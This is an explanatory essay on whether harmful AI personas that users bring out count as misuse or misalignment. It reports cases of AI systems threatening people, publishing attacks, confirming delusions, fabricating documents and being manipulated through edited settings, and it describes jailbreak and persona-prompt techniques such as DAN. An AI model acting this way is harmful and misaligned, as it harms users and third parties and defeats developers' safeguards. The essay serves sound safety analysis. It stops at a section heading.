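# Whether harmful characters that users bring out in AI systems count as misuse or misalignment

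## How a user can change a chatbot's character

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write as many different characters, and users have considerable influence over which one they get. Suppose a man organizes a small chess league's matches with an AI agent, a program in which a language model reads email, sends replies and takes other actions without asking permission each time. For fun, he writes in its settings that it is a hot-tempered pirate captain who never backs down. The members enjoy it, but some weeks later a stranger from another club disputes a result, and the agent replies that it has found out where he works and will write to his employer unless he drops the complaint. It sends this threat even though the man wanted jokes and the company behind the model had trained it not to threaten anyone.

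Researchers use the word "persona" for the character a model acts as in a conversation or task, including its apparent traits, aims and manner. The pirate captain is a user-induced misaligned persona, meaning one that appears because of a user's input and acts in harmful ways the developer did not intend. The man is an ordinary user, with no special skill and no intention of causing serious harm.

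### Where the characters come from

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete. Much of the text is about people, so predicting it well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model*, a paper by three of the company's researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model fresh from pre-training continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference, which required some working representation of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know. Predicting speeches and forum arguments takes the same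 kind of representation, and by the end of pre-training the model can continue text in a vast range of voices.

At this point the model has no character of its own. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* points out that such a "base model", given a question about the capital of France, may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common on the internet. The model becomes useful when the text is laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model fills in the assistant's lines.

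In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model so that it writes those lines the way they want. OpenAI's early version of the procedure, published in 2022, began with example chats written by people. Then 40 contractors ranked the model's answers, and further training made the model more likely to give the kind of answers they preferred. The result is the assistant persona, the default helpful character that a developer trains its model to present.

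According to the persona selection model, a theory about language models, post-training selects and refines one of the characters the model learned in pre-training, and users of the finished chatbot interact mainly with that character. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is original, and it goes back to an older picture of language models as simulators of many characters. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) argues that, as a consequence, the base model should already contain all the ingredients of the character that users later meet.

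There is decent evidence for that from inside the models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the models' internal activity for each role and compared it with the activity of the same models answering as themselves. The roles differed most in, roughly, how much they resembled the default assistant, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The base version of one of the models, the only one available to the researchers, already showed nearly the same pattern. When they pushed the internal activity of two base models towards the assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or a consultant.

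What a user types later on can disturb this arrangement because the model is still continuing a text, and everything in the text is a clue to who is speaking. The clues include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts), the user's messages, and the model's own earlier replies. If the clues point to a pirate, the model will probably continue as a pirate. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers models towards the assistant's region "but only loosely tethers them to it". When they pushed one model, Qwen 3 32B, slightly away from that region, told it that it was a debugger and asked its name, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience, instead of giving its own name. None of their three models was at the frontier even in January 2026, so their results don't show how loosely the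 models in the big commercial products are tethered.

### What remains disputed

The main uncertainty, which Marks and colleagues raise themselves, is how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers. They describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the assistant as a mask and could in principle take it off. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs characters but has no goals of its own, so any goals it pursues are the character's. Between these is the "router" view, in which post-training gives the model a simple mechanism for choosing which character to show, and that mechanism can serve an end that no single character has. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep users engaged, which could end up switching between characters until one holds the user's attention. Two further possibilities are that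 an intermediate character is playing the assistant, and that a storyline leads a well-meaning assistant to behave badly.

On the operating-system view, the pirate's threat belongs to a character that the user brought out. On the shoggoth view, it might reveal something that was there all along. On the router view, the developer's training choices could have made the model more likely to slip into that character.

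The experiments so far rule out little more than the extreme views. In one, researchers wrote the start of a user's message, which said that a coin flip would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes (planning the poisoning of a city's water), and had the model finish the message. It wrote "heads", the outcome it preferred, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base model typically split about evenly across variants of the test. The assistant's preferences therefore affect text written in the user's voice, which shouldn't happen if the model is purely a text predictor. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also reports that post-trained models can recognise their own writing from a sentence or two, whereas base models cannot, and interprets this as recognition of the assistant character in particular. The assistant therefore seems to have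 a special status among the characters a model can play.

A more basic complaint is that the theory could explain opposite results equally well. Much of its support comes from experiments in which researchers retrain a model on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and find that it turns malicious in unrelated conversations. According to the theory, the model has inferred what sort of character would write such code. One commenter on the version of *the persona selection model* posted to the forum LessWrong objected that the opposite result would have fitted just as well, since most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples looked egregious, and gave another case where the opposite result would be harder to justify, in which a model trained to use outdated bird names starts to answer as if it were living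 in the nineteenth century. The commenter granted that this case was difficult to explain away. It still seems fair to ask for surprising predictions made in advance.

The theory may also become less accurate over time. It assumes that models' behaviour comes mostly from pre-training, but developers keep adding post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the theory predicted behaviour no worse at the end of 2025 than before, though they call this an intuition. Another LessWrong commenter expected heavy reinforcement learning to erase the difference between the assistant and the model underneath. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* treats the theory as an incomplete description even of present systems. *The persona selection model* ends with a list of open questions,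 the first of which is what exactly a persona is.

Researchers can directly observe that a user's input changes which character a model presents, and that some of those characters behave worse than the default one. This is true whether or not there is a "shoggoth", an alien agent with its own goals, behind the characters.

### Requested, configured and drifted personas

Users bring out new characters in three ways, the simplest of which is to ask. They can tell the chatbot to play a part or ask a question that assumes it already has that part. In February 2024, according to Understanding AI, a Reddit user asked Microsoft's Copilot whether he could still call it Copilot, since he didn't like its new name, SupremacyAGI, or his legal duty to worship it. Both the name and the duty were made up. Copilot adopted the persona and told people who tried the prompt that it was their master and that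 disobedience would bring pain, torture and death. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and patched it within days.

Most people who passed that prompt around presumably wanted to see something funny. The "DAN" prompt of December 2022 used the same technique to get material that ChatGPT normally refused to provide, by telling it to play a character free of all rules. An observer can therefore infer little about a user's intention from a request for a character. A character can also be far from the default without being harmful. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally distant from the assistant, but only the demon was much more willing to help with harmful requests.

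A configured persona is one that the user writes into lasting settings. OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, keeps the agent's personality, values and communication style in a text file named SOUL.md. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agent reads this file at the start of every session. The user therefore writes the character once and it is present in each session, including when nobody is watching.

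The real case closest to the chess league involves such a file. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a code change submitted by an agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him. Willison (2026) noted the episode at the time in *12th February 2026*. The person running the agent later came forward anonymously and published the SOUL.md file, which Shambaugh (2026) reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or other AIs bully it, and not to be an asshole. It contains no instruction to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

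The anonymous owner denies having ordered the post or read it before it went up. Shambaugh can't verify that, and he gives 75% odds that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. Even if the agent acted on its own, it may have written part of its own character, because the file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it and the owner doesn't know when some of the more combative lines appeared.

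Drifted personas arise without anyone asking for them. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had used ChatGPT for years for things like recipes. In May 2025 he asked it about the number pi, and over several weeks the chatbot falsely persuaded him that he had found a mathematical framework that could break all known encryption. He stayed up late and wrote to computer scientists to warn them. Understanding AI suggests that once a reply that flatters the user is part of the conversation, the model treats it as a clue to the character it is playing, and the next reply flatters more, though the publication cautions that nobody can be sure this explains Brooks's case.

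Lu and colleagues reproduced something similar under controlled conditions, with other AI models playing the users. Their three models stayed close to the assistant persona through long conversations about coding and moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dwelt on the nature of AI. In one of these, Qwen told a simulated user whose family had begun to worry, "You're not losing touch with reality." The researchers then replayed the user's messages while holding the model's internal activity within its normal range, and Qwen answered with sensible caution. This is fairly good evidence that the change of character was producing the bad advice. How close a model was to the assistant persona after each turn depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on how close it had been before, so "drift" may suggest too much momentum. In the one case where a user went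 back to ordinary practical questions, after asking the model to play an insider-trading broker, the default character largely returned.

### Planted text and retraining

An agent that opens a web page or an email may read instructions that a stranger planted there to change its behaviour. The model takes in all of its text together, so it may follow them. This is a borderline case because the character changes through input, as in the three routes, but a hostile third party supplied the input and the user is one of the victims.

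In some cases, a chatbot's developer and its users may both contribute to a change in its character. In July 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that answers posts on the social network X published antisemitic messages for about 16 hours and called itself MechaHitler. xAI blamed an unauthorised update that had added instructions to the bot's input, including a statement that it was not afraid to offend. But the bot could also see live posts from X users, many of whom were goading it or spreading its worst lines, and the Grok chatbot on xAI's own website did not change in the same way. An Understanding AI article described it as plausible that the attention pushed the character further.

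Retraining is different in kind, and a piece of notation from *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes the difference exact. The paper writes the average strength with which a model expresses a persona $p$ as

$$E_p(\theta; c, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine how it responds), $c$ for the system prompt that specifies a persona, and $x$ for the situation in which the persona can show itself. The value can be low under the default prompt and high once $c$ asks for $p$. If $x$ includes the conversation so far, then all three routes work by changing $c$ or $x$. The weights stay as they were. Take away the settings file or begin a new conversation, and the old character is back; the developer's other customers never saw a change.

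Retraining, which ordinary chatbot users don't do, changes $\theta$, so the new disposition appears even in conversations that contain no hint of it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to get money quickly, the retrained model suggested robbing a bank.

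### Misuse or misalignment

People who manage AI risks mostly sort them by the source of the bad intention. Misuse is harm that a user intentionally gets the system to cause against the developer's intent. Misalignment is harm that the system itself knowingly causes against the developer's intent, though the exact wording varies by developer. Both terms recur in safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules for the risks they assess and the safeguards they must have. The terms also shape safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

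The pirate captain case fits neither misuse nor misalignment well. The user chose the character but did not intend anyone to receive a threat, and misuse requires someone who intended the harm. The agent did write the threat, against its developer's wishes, but it was playing a character the user had assigned, and it is unclear whether a model playing a part does harm "knowingly". Both categories fit a drifted persona even less well, because the user did not choose the character.

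An ordinary user's input can bring out a character that does harm neither the user nor the developer wanted. Whether this is classed as misuse, misalignment, a mix of the two, or a separate category affects who is responsible for the threat, whether the developer has to report it, and which safeguards the developer should have tested beforehand.

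## How often ordinary use produces harmful characters

Relevant published figures range from fewer than one conversation in a thousand to nearly nine answers in ten, mostly because the researchers counted different things. The high figures come from laboratories, where someone picks a prompt or a story that seems likely to cause trouble and counts how often the model goes along with it. The low figures come from real traffic, a large share of which is people getting help with software. Both measure propensity, which is how often a model behaves in a given way under given conditions rather than whether it can, but they measure it under very different conditions.

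It also matters whether a model wrote something harmful or did something harmful. Nearly all of the numbers are about what models wrote, while the evidence about what they did consists of individual cases.

### Requested personas

Lu and colleagues tested requested personas on their three open models. They drew 1,100 prompts from an existing collection of jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around a model's safeguards. Each prompt told the model to be someone likely to comply, such as an extremist who favours violence, and then asked a question that such a person would answer harmfully. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same sort of question was asked without the character. An AI model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

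We can't infer much from these numbers about the man with the pirate captain. The jailbreak writers chose characters for their willingness to do harm, and the questions were direct requests for harmful material, so someone who sends a jailbreak with one of these questions probably wants the answer.

In *Eliciting and Analyzing Emergent Misalignment in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models*, Panpatil, Dingeto and Park (2025) tried to make AI models behave badly without a jailbreak. They manually tested Claude Opus 4 until they had ten conversations in which it did something it shouldn't, then turned these into an automated test called MisalignmentBench. In each scenario the model has a role, such as earthquake relief coordinator, and the user slowly raises the stakes until the role's mission conflicts with honesty or with care for people. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, plays the user,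 following the original conversation about 80% of the time and improvising the rest.

The researchers ran each scenario once on each of five models, and 38 of the 50 runs (76%) produced the behaviour they were looking for. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model each showed it in nine of the ten scenarios, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B in eight, and Claude Sonnet 4 in four. Two scenarios produced it in all five models. In one of these, the model tries to prevent a war between two fictional countries and invents paperwork for negotiations that never happened. In the earthquake scenario, which produced the behaviour in four models, the model first sends the only medical kit to a person who will die without it. After a reprimand for ignoring an efficiency score, it sends the kit to three people who would have survived anyway.

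I'd be wrong to read the 76% as the share of role-plays that go bad.

The 76% rate measures how often ten stories worked again after being chosen because they had already worked once on Claude Opus 4. The automated versions still failed twice on that same model, which suggests that a single run can easily go either way. With ten runs per model, even the gap between Anthropic's two models could be partly luck. The AI model that applied the pressure also judged whether it had succeeded. The scenarios told the target to reason in a space it was led to think was private. Panpatil and colleagues found that this made success much more likely, and an ordinary user would have no reason to do it.

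The results also concern words inside a story, and no real minister received a forged memo. Whether a character's lie counts as the model's own is a separate question. The test does show that gradual pressure can work where a blunt request would fail, so a developer who tests only single questions will miss this effect. The five models were current in 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

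### Configured personas

Researchers have observed the actions of agents whose characters are written into their settings, but there are no figures for how often those characters turn harmful. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up six agents with OpenClaw, a program that keeps an agent's personality in a text file. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could use email and the chat service Discord, run commands on their own machines, and edit any of their own files, including the ones that defined their character. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail.

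Most of what went wrong was a security failure and had nothing to do with character. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails because he said he was in a hurry. Another refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. In a third case, a researcher changed their display name to the owner's and opened a new private channel, and the agent took them for the owner and wiped its own memory and character files. The agents kept behaving like helpful assistants but didn't check whom they were helping.

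Two cases come closer to a change of character. In one, an agent called Ash had named six researchers in a post without their consent. One of them, Alex, told Ash how upset he was and rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash deleted the names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it refused to delete its memory altogether. It dropped the plan to leave as soon as its owner told it that the server belonged to Ash. Shapira and colleagues attribute Ash's behavior to the model's training to be helpful and to respond to distress. If they are right, Ash was still the assistant persona, responding to pressure, and no new character had appeared.

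The other case looks more like a configured persona. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. He could edit the document at any time, and he added "holidays" on which the agent was to behave differently. On one, Ash was to use pirate jargon, and on another it was to try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions and it eventually complied in every case. It sent another agent manipulative emails, and when he added a list of banned members, it removed people from the server.

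Those actions had real effects, though only on a laboratory's own chat server. But the man who wrote the holidays didn't own the agent and meant to corrupt it, so this case belongs with planted text. None of the cases involves an owner whose own playful settings produced a harmful character. The agents also often resisted, and one refused more than fourteen variations on a malicious request, including some framed as role-play with cartoon characters.

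Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate how often they occur. Their set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which warns owners not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent.

That leaves the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh as the best real example of a configured persona doing harm, though nobody has confirmed that it acted on its own. We can't estimate a rate from this one case. Moltbook, a social network for agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, but registered accounts may be inactive, and most people who encounter a rude or threatening agent presumably don't publish an investigation.

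Controlled experiments could narrow this down. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook. In one experiment, only the personality file differs between agents, which isolates the effect of what the owner wrote. The researchers stopped the agents from editing the file because of what had happened to Shambaugh, so the design leaves out a process that may have mattered in the real case. *CONTRA* (2026) automates the search for settings under which an agent uses one of its skills harmfully. Such a search can find dangerous settings that nobody had thought of, but it doesn't measure how many owners write them.

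A model can also gradually stop playing the character it was assigned. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses "persona drift" in this sense and cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) adds that the model was LLaMA-2-70B, now an old model, talking to itself. A likely reason for the drift is that the standing instructions influence the model less as the conversation gets longer.

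This is only mildly reassuring about the pirate captain, because the character comes back with every new session. As a conversation gets longer, models also stop following restrictions that users have set, so an instruction never to threaten anyone could fade along with the captain's jokes.

### Drifted personas

To study drift in the other sense, away from the default assistant, researchers need a way to measure how far a model has moved. Lu and colleagues derived one from their comparison of roles, using activations, the long lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it writes. They took the average for replies in which the model answered as itself and subtracted the average for replies in which it fully played some other role:

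$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The result, $v$, is the "Assistant Axis", a direction that points from other characters towards the assistant. For any later reply with activations $h$, the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far along that direction the model is, and a higher value means it more closely resembles the default assistant.

They then had AI models play the user in conversations with their three target models, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four subjects. They used Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as simulated users, in case one of them behaved unusually. The target models drifted in therapy-like conversations and in those about AI's nature whichever model played the user, while help with writing or code caused little drift. The messages that caused the most drift included emotional confessions, demands that the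 model stop hedging about itself, and requests for creative writing in a particular voice. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the model from drifting.

Nobody in these conversations was trying to break the model, so they resemble ordinary use more closely than any jailbreak does. However, the experiment measured distance from the assistant and didn't count harmful replies. To test the link to harm, the researchers opened 2,750 conversations with different roles and an innocent question, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions in turn. The further a model was from the assistant after the opening, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring these correlations shows that distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation, so a good deal depends on which character the model is playing. Replies close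 to the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

The long conversations that ended badly are case studies. Qwen promised a lonely user that it would be with them forever and never ask them to talk to anyone else. Llama encouraged a distressed user who spoke of leaving the world behind. In each case, a person or an AI model wrote the user's messages to elicit worrying replies, so these conversations show what drift can lead to but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

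The method that had restored Qwen's caution with the user whose family was worried is called "activation capping". It stops the projection from falling below a chosen floor $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the projection is above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is below $\tau$, the formula adds enough of $v$ to raise it to $\tau$. The team set $\tau$ near the assistant's typical value and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

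Capping is only a partial fix, though. If it removes 60% of harmful answers from a starting rate of 65% to 88%, about a quarter to a third of all answers are still harmful, which is many times the rate without a jailbreak. Either the cap still lets the model drift too far from the assistant character, or a character close to the assistant can still do harm.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that drift occurs across developers. This is somewhat at odds with the finding that coding keeps models in character, but those conversations lasted at most 15 turns, while the *ContextEcho* sessions ran to as many as 1,500 steps. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Condensing the earlier part of the session into a summary, as coding agents do when they run out of context, didn't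 reliably undo the drift, but inserting one short exchange largely did.

The drift in *ContextEcho* appeared mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves, and such changes don't necessarily make a coding agent dangerous. The result makes it harder to dismiss drift as a weakness of small open models, but it doesn't show how often large ones cause harm.

### Rates from real conversations

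*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 60% were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations and those in which the user showed malicious intent, and another rated the rest for several kinds of harm to the user's judgement.

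The category closest to a harmful drifted persona is "reality distortion potential". The researchers rated it severe when Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information, which happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They also looked for signs that a user had been affected, such as acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions out of line with their own values in 0.018%.

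Some of the conversations closely resemble what happened to Allan Brooks. In one group, Claude spent 30 to 50 or more exchanges agreeing that a user was the target of a conspiracy, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it endorsed users' claims to be prophets or gods. Most commonly, Claude flattered users by agreeing with what they already believed, and in most groups the problem worsened as the conversation went on. Other users gave Claude a role directly, calling it "Master" or "owner" and asking its permission for everyday decisions.

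The risk was also concentrated in certain subjects. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. This fits the laboratory finding that emotional conversations move a model away from the assistant character while technical ones don't. A simpler explanation is that a chatbot has more opportunity to mislead someone about a partner's motives than about code, which the user can test by running it.

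The study did not measure personas, however, so 0.076% is not the rate of harmful characters. The figure includes fabrications by a chatbot that was otherwise behaving normally. It excludes harm to third parties, such as a threat to a stranger from another chess club. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so a delusion built up over weeks and many chats may look mild in each.

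Measurement error matters more than usual at rates this low. The AI rater came within one level of human raters over 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so mistaking "moderate" for "severe" would count as a success. If the AI rater wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the reported figure. Other errors lead to undercounting. The initial filter missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations, and many users who regretted following the chatbot's advice would never have returned to tell it so.

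Two further results suggest that developers shouldn't wait for complaints. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Such conversations also became more common in feedback collected between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed too.

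### Why laboratory rates do not carry over

The relation between the two kinds of evidence is easiest to see in a formula. Let $H$ be the event that a conversation produces a harmful persona, and let $s$ stand for the different situations that users create. Then

$$P(H) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(H \mid s)$$

Laboratory studies estimate $P(H \mid s)$, the chance of harm in a given situation, for a few situations that researchers have chosen. They don't estimate $P(s)$, how often real users create those situations. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contained a persona jailbreak and that it worked 65% of the time. Jailbreaks would then produce harmful characters in 0.0065% of conversations. If one conversation in 100 contained a jailbreak, the same success rate would produce them in 0.65%.

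The chance of harm in a given situation may also differ outside the laboratory. Lu and colleagues gave their models no standing instructions in the drift experiments, whereas a company can add instructions and filters to its product, which should lower the rate. But their conversations ended after 15 turns, while Brooks talked to ChatGPT for weeks. A simulated user may also give up sooner, or push harder, than a person would. Nobody can tell from the existing experiments which of these effects is larger.

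Developers could supply some of the missing data because they hold the conversations. Lu and colleagues suggest monitoring deployed models by their projection onto the Assistant Axis. Combined with a privacy-preserving study like the one on Claude, this could show how often models leave the assistant persona in real conversations and how many of those conversations lead to harm. It would work less well for lasting agents. An owner can run an agent on a downloaded model, where no developer sees what it does, and the people it harms may not know what its owner wrote in the settings.

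## The case for calling it misuse

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe misuse in terms of what the user is trying to do. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) counts a case as misuse if the user "intentionally instructs" the system to do something harmful that its developer did not want. Its example is a hacker who gets an AI system's help with attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, separates a "malicious user", who uses the model to cause severe harm, from a "misaligned model", which causes the harm autonomously. It plans different safeguards for each but does not define misuse.

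DeepMind's researchers worded their definition of misuse in several ways, and the wording affects whether it covers unintended harm. The version above could cover someone who gives an instruction on purpose without realising that it will do harm, as the man with the pirate captain arguably did when he wrote that his agent never backs down. But elsewhere the paper says that misuse means a human "deliberately uses the AI system to cause harm", and a diagram gives the key driver of the risk as "The user is an adversary", both of which exclude him. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a short announcement of the same work, also excludes him because it refers to a human using the system "for harmful purposes".

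Together, the definitions require that the user intends harm, instructs the system to cause it, and acts against the developer's wishes. Shah and colleagues sort risks this way because a bad human actor calls for different safeguards from a bad AI system. They aren't assigning blame, and they say their risk areas overlap and don't cover everything.

Both documents are mainly about disasters. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a threat to one chess player falls far below that threshold. DeepMind's researchers, though, say their risk areas apply to harms from AI in general. OpenAI's categories may also change soon. In May 2026 the company still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but in August it said it was rewriting the document, according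 to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Testing the three conditions

People who request a character differ in whether they intend harm. Someone who tells a model to be a violent extremist and then asks for an extremist's advice, as in the jailbreaks that Lu and colleagues tested, very likely wants the advice. The people who got Copilot to demand worship as SupremacyAGI presumably did it for amusement, and it threatened only them.

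With configured characters, the evidence about intent may lie outside anything the model wrote. An agent attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, and he can't rule out that its owner directed or approved the attack. If so, it was an ordinary case of misuse, but not if the agent acted on its own, which Shambaugh thinks more likely. The settings file and the blog post would be word for word the same in both cases. Similarly, Shah and colleagues think that examining the model can be enough to assess misalignment, at least for specific inputs, but that assessing misuse requires looking at the wider setting in which people use the model.

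The case for misuse is weakest for drifted characters. Allan Brooks began with a question about pi, and he was the main victim of what followed. An AI filter detected no intent to harm in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated severe for reality distortion.

Requiring an instruction is a similar problem, because users often instruct the system to do something other than the harm. In their longer discussion, Shah and colleagues replace "instructs" with "uses", and give asking, modifying and deploying as examples, which clearly covers editing a settings file. But the user must still be using the system to cause harm, and the man in the chess league used his to organise matches and amuse the members. The earthquake scenario that Panpatil and colleagues ran is more borderline, since the model misdirected the medical kit only after it was reprimanded for ignoring an efficiency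 score. The reprimand put pressure on the model to do something harmful but didn't order it to. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, some of the messages that made models drift furthest were emotional confessions, which don't instruct the model to do anything.

Almost every case meets the requirement that the harm go against the developer's wishes, but this can't settle the classification because DeepMind's definition of misalignment contains the same requirement. It is more informative to ask whether the user is defying the developer. Commercial chatbots generally allow role-play, so a person who asks a chatbot to play a pirate isn't doing so, but a person who pastes in a jailbreak usually knows that the developer has tried to prevent what they are doing.

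On a strict reading, misuse covers people who request or configure a character because they want the harm it will do. It leaves out most of the harmful characters that ordinary users bring out.

### The argument from the user's input

Someone could accept all of this and reply that the definitions are too narrow. On this argument, the character would never have appeared without the user's input, and users are responsible for harm that depends on their input. The safeguards that work against such harm are also the ones aimed at users. Developers should therefore handle it as misuse, as they do with hackers and fraudsters.

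The characters depend on the user's input. The default character returns once the user removes that input, and in the jailbreak tests harmful answers were at least fourteen times as common when the prompt assigned a character.

But every output of a language model depends on its input. If a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, the parent's question was just as necessary to the harm, yet nobody would say the parent misused the chatbot. The output also depends just as much on the developer's training. The argument therefore works only if its proponents can explain which kinds of input count as misuse.

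One forum post treats early jailbreaks of ChatGPT, such as the DAN prompt, as misuse. The author argues that clever users engineer these prompts, often after a lot of trial and error, to get something the model would otherwise withhold, whereas a misaligned model would pursue something unintended without such help. The author also thinks critics set a very high bar when they ask that a product never do what its makers dislike, even if the user wants it to. Neither kitchenware nor people meet that standard. The author would still call their own grandmother aligned, even though con artists get decent people to act against their values all the time.

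Several replies discussed the grandmother example. One commenter wrote that she isn't a dangerous person if she would turn violent only after someone had drugged her, unlike someone who turns violent at a mild insult. On this view, bad behaviour is worrying when it takes so little effort to bring out that a user could plausibly cause it by mistake.

The known cases differ much more in how much effort the user made than in whether the behavior depended on the user's input. DAN took deliberate engineering. SupremacyAGI took one message, though somebody had to think of it. The settings file of the agent that attacked Shambaugh contained none of the usual tricks, and Brooks made no effort to change ChatGPT's character. So the forum post makes a good case that DAN was misuse, but its argument doesn't apply to most of what happens to ordinary users. The post even describes the safeguards as meant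 to keep offensive output from appearing in normal use, which suggests that a failure in normal use would count differently.

Another reply was that a jailbroken model is still misaligned with the company that trained it to refuse, even if it does what the user wants. The answer was that a tool isn't acting when someone uses it. Nobody says that deepfake software is misaligned when a person makes pornography with it. The comparison seems reasonable for a chatbot that recites bomb-making instructions on request, but it is less convincing for an agent that looks up a stranger's workplace and writes a threat while its owner is doing something else.

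A third commenter rejected the comparison with people and kitchenware, because an attacker can anonymously try thousands of inputs on a chatbot but not on a person, and because a chatbot connected to real equipment might well treat its actions as part of a game. The commenter wanted developers to meet the standards of software security instead. A developer could accept that standard and still call the attacks misuse, so this reply is more about how much protection developers owe people than about what to call the failure.

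Microsoft's Bing Chat also came up in the debate, because it had been berating users and insisting they were wrong about plain facts. One commenter thought this was closer to an alignment failure than a user tricking a model into writing a slur. Another agreed, because nobody seemed to have written prompts designed to cause the behavior, and neither Microsoft nor the users appeared to want it. That description also fits drifted personas almost exactly.

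### Whose harm it is

The person who supplied the input is most plausibly responsible for the harm when they intended it. A hacker who gets attack code from a chatbot is responsible for the attack much as he would be if he had found the code in a book. An ordinary user lacks that intention, and the model may also have supplied most of the harmful content. In the chess league example, the man was bad-tempered and refused to back down, but the agent searched for the stranger's workplace and came up with both the idea of writing to his employer and the threat.

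A defender of the misuse view could answer that the man still took a risk with other people by giving a quarrelsome character access to email and letting it write to strangers without checking. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to the owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh. But it describes carelessness, and both developers' categories require malice or something close to it. A category of "careless use" might suit these owners, but it would need its own safeguards, such as warnings and safer default settings. (Whether a careless owner is legally at fault is a separate question.) The category would not suit Brooks, who had no particular reason to think that questions about mathematics were risky, and holding him responsible for the harm would mean blaming the victim because he kept talking.

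### Whether safeguards aimed at users work

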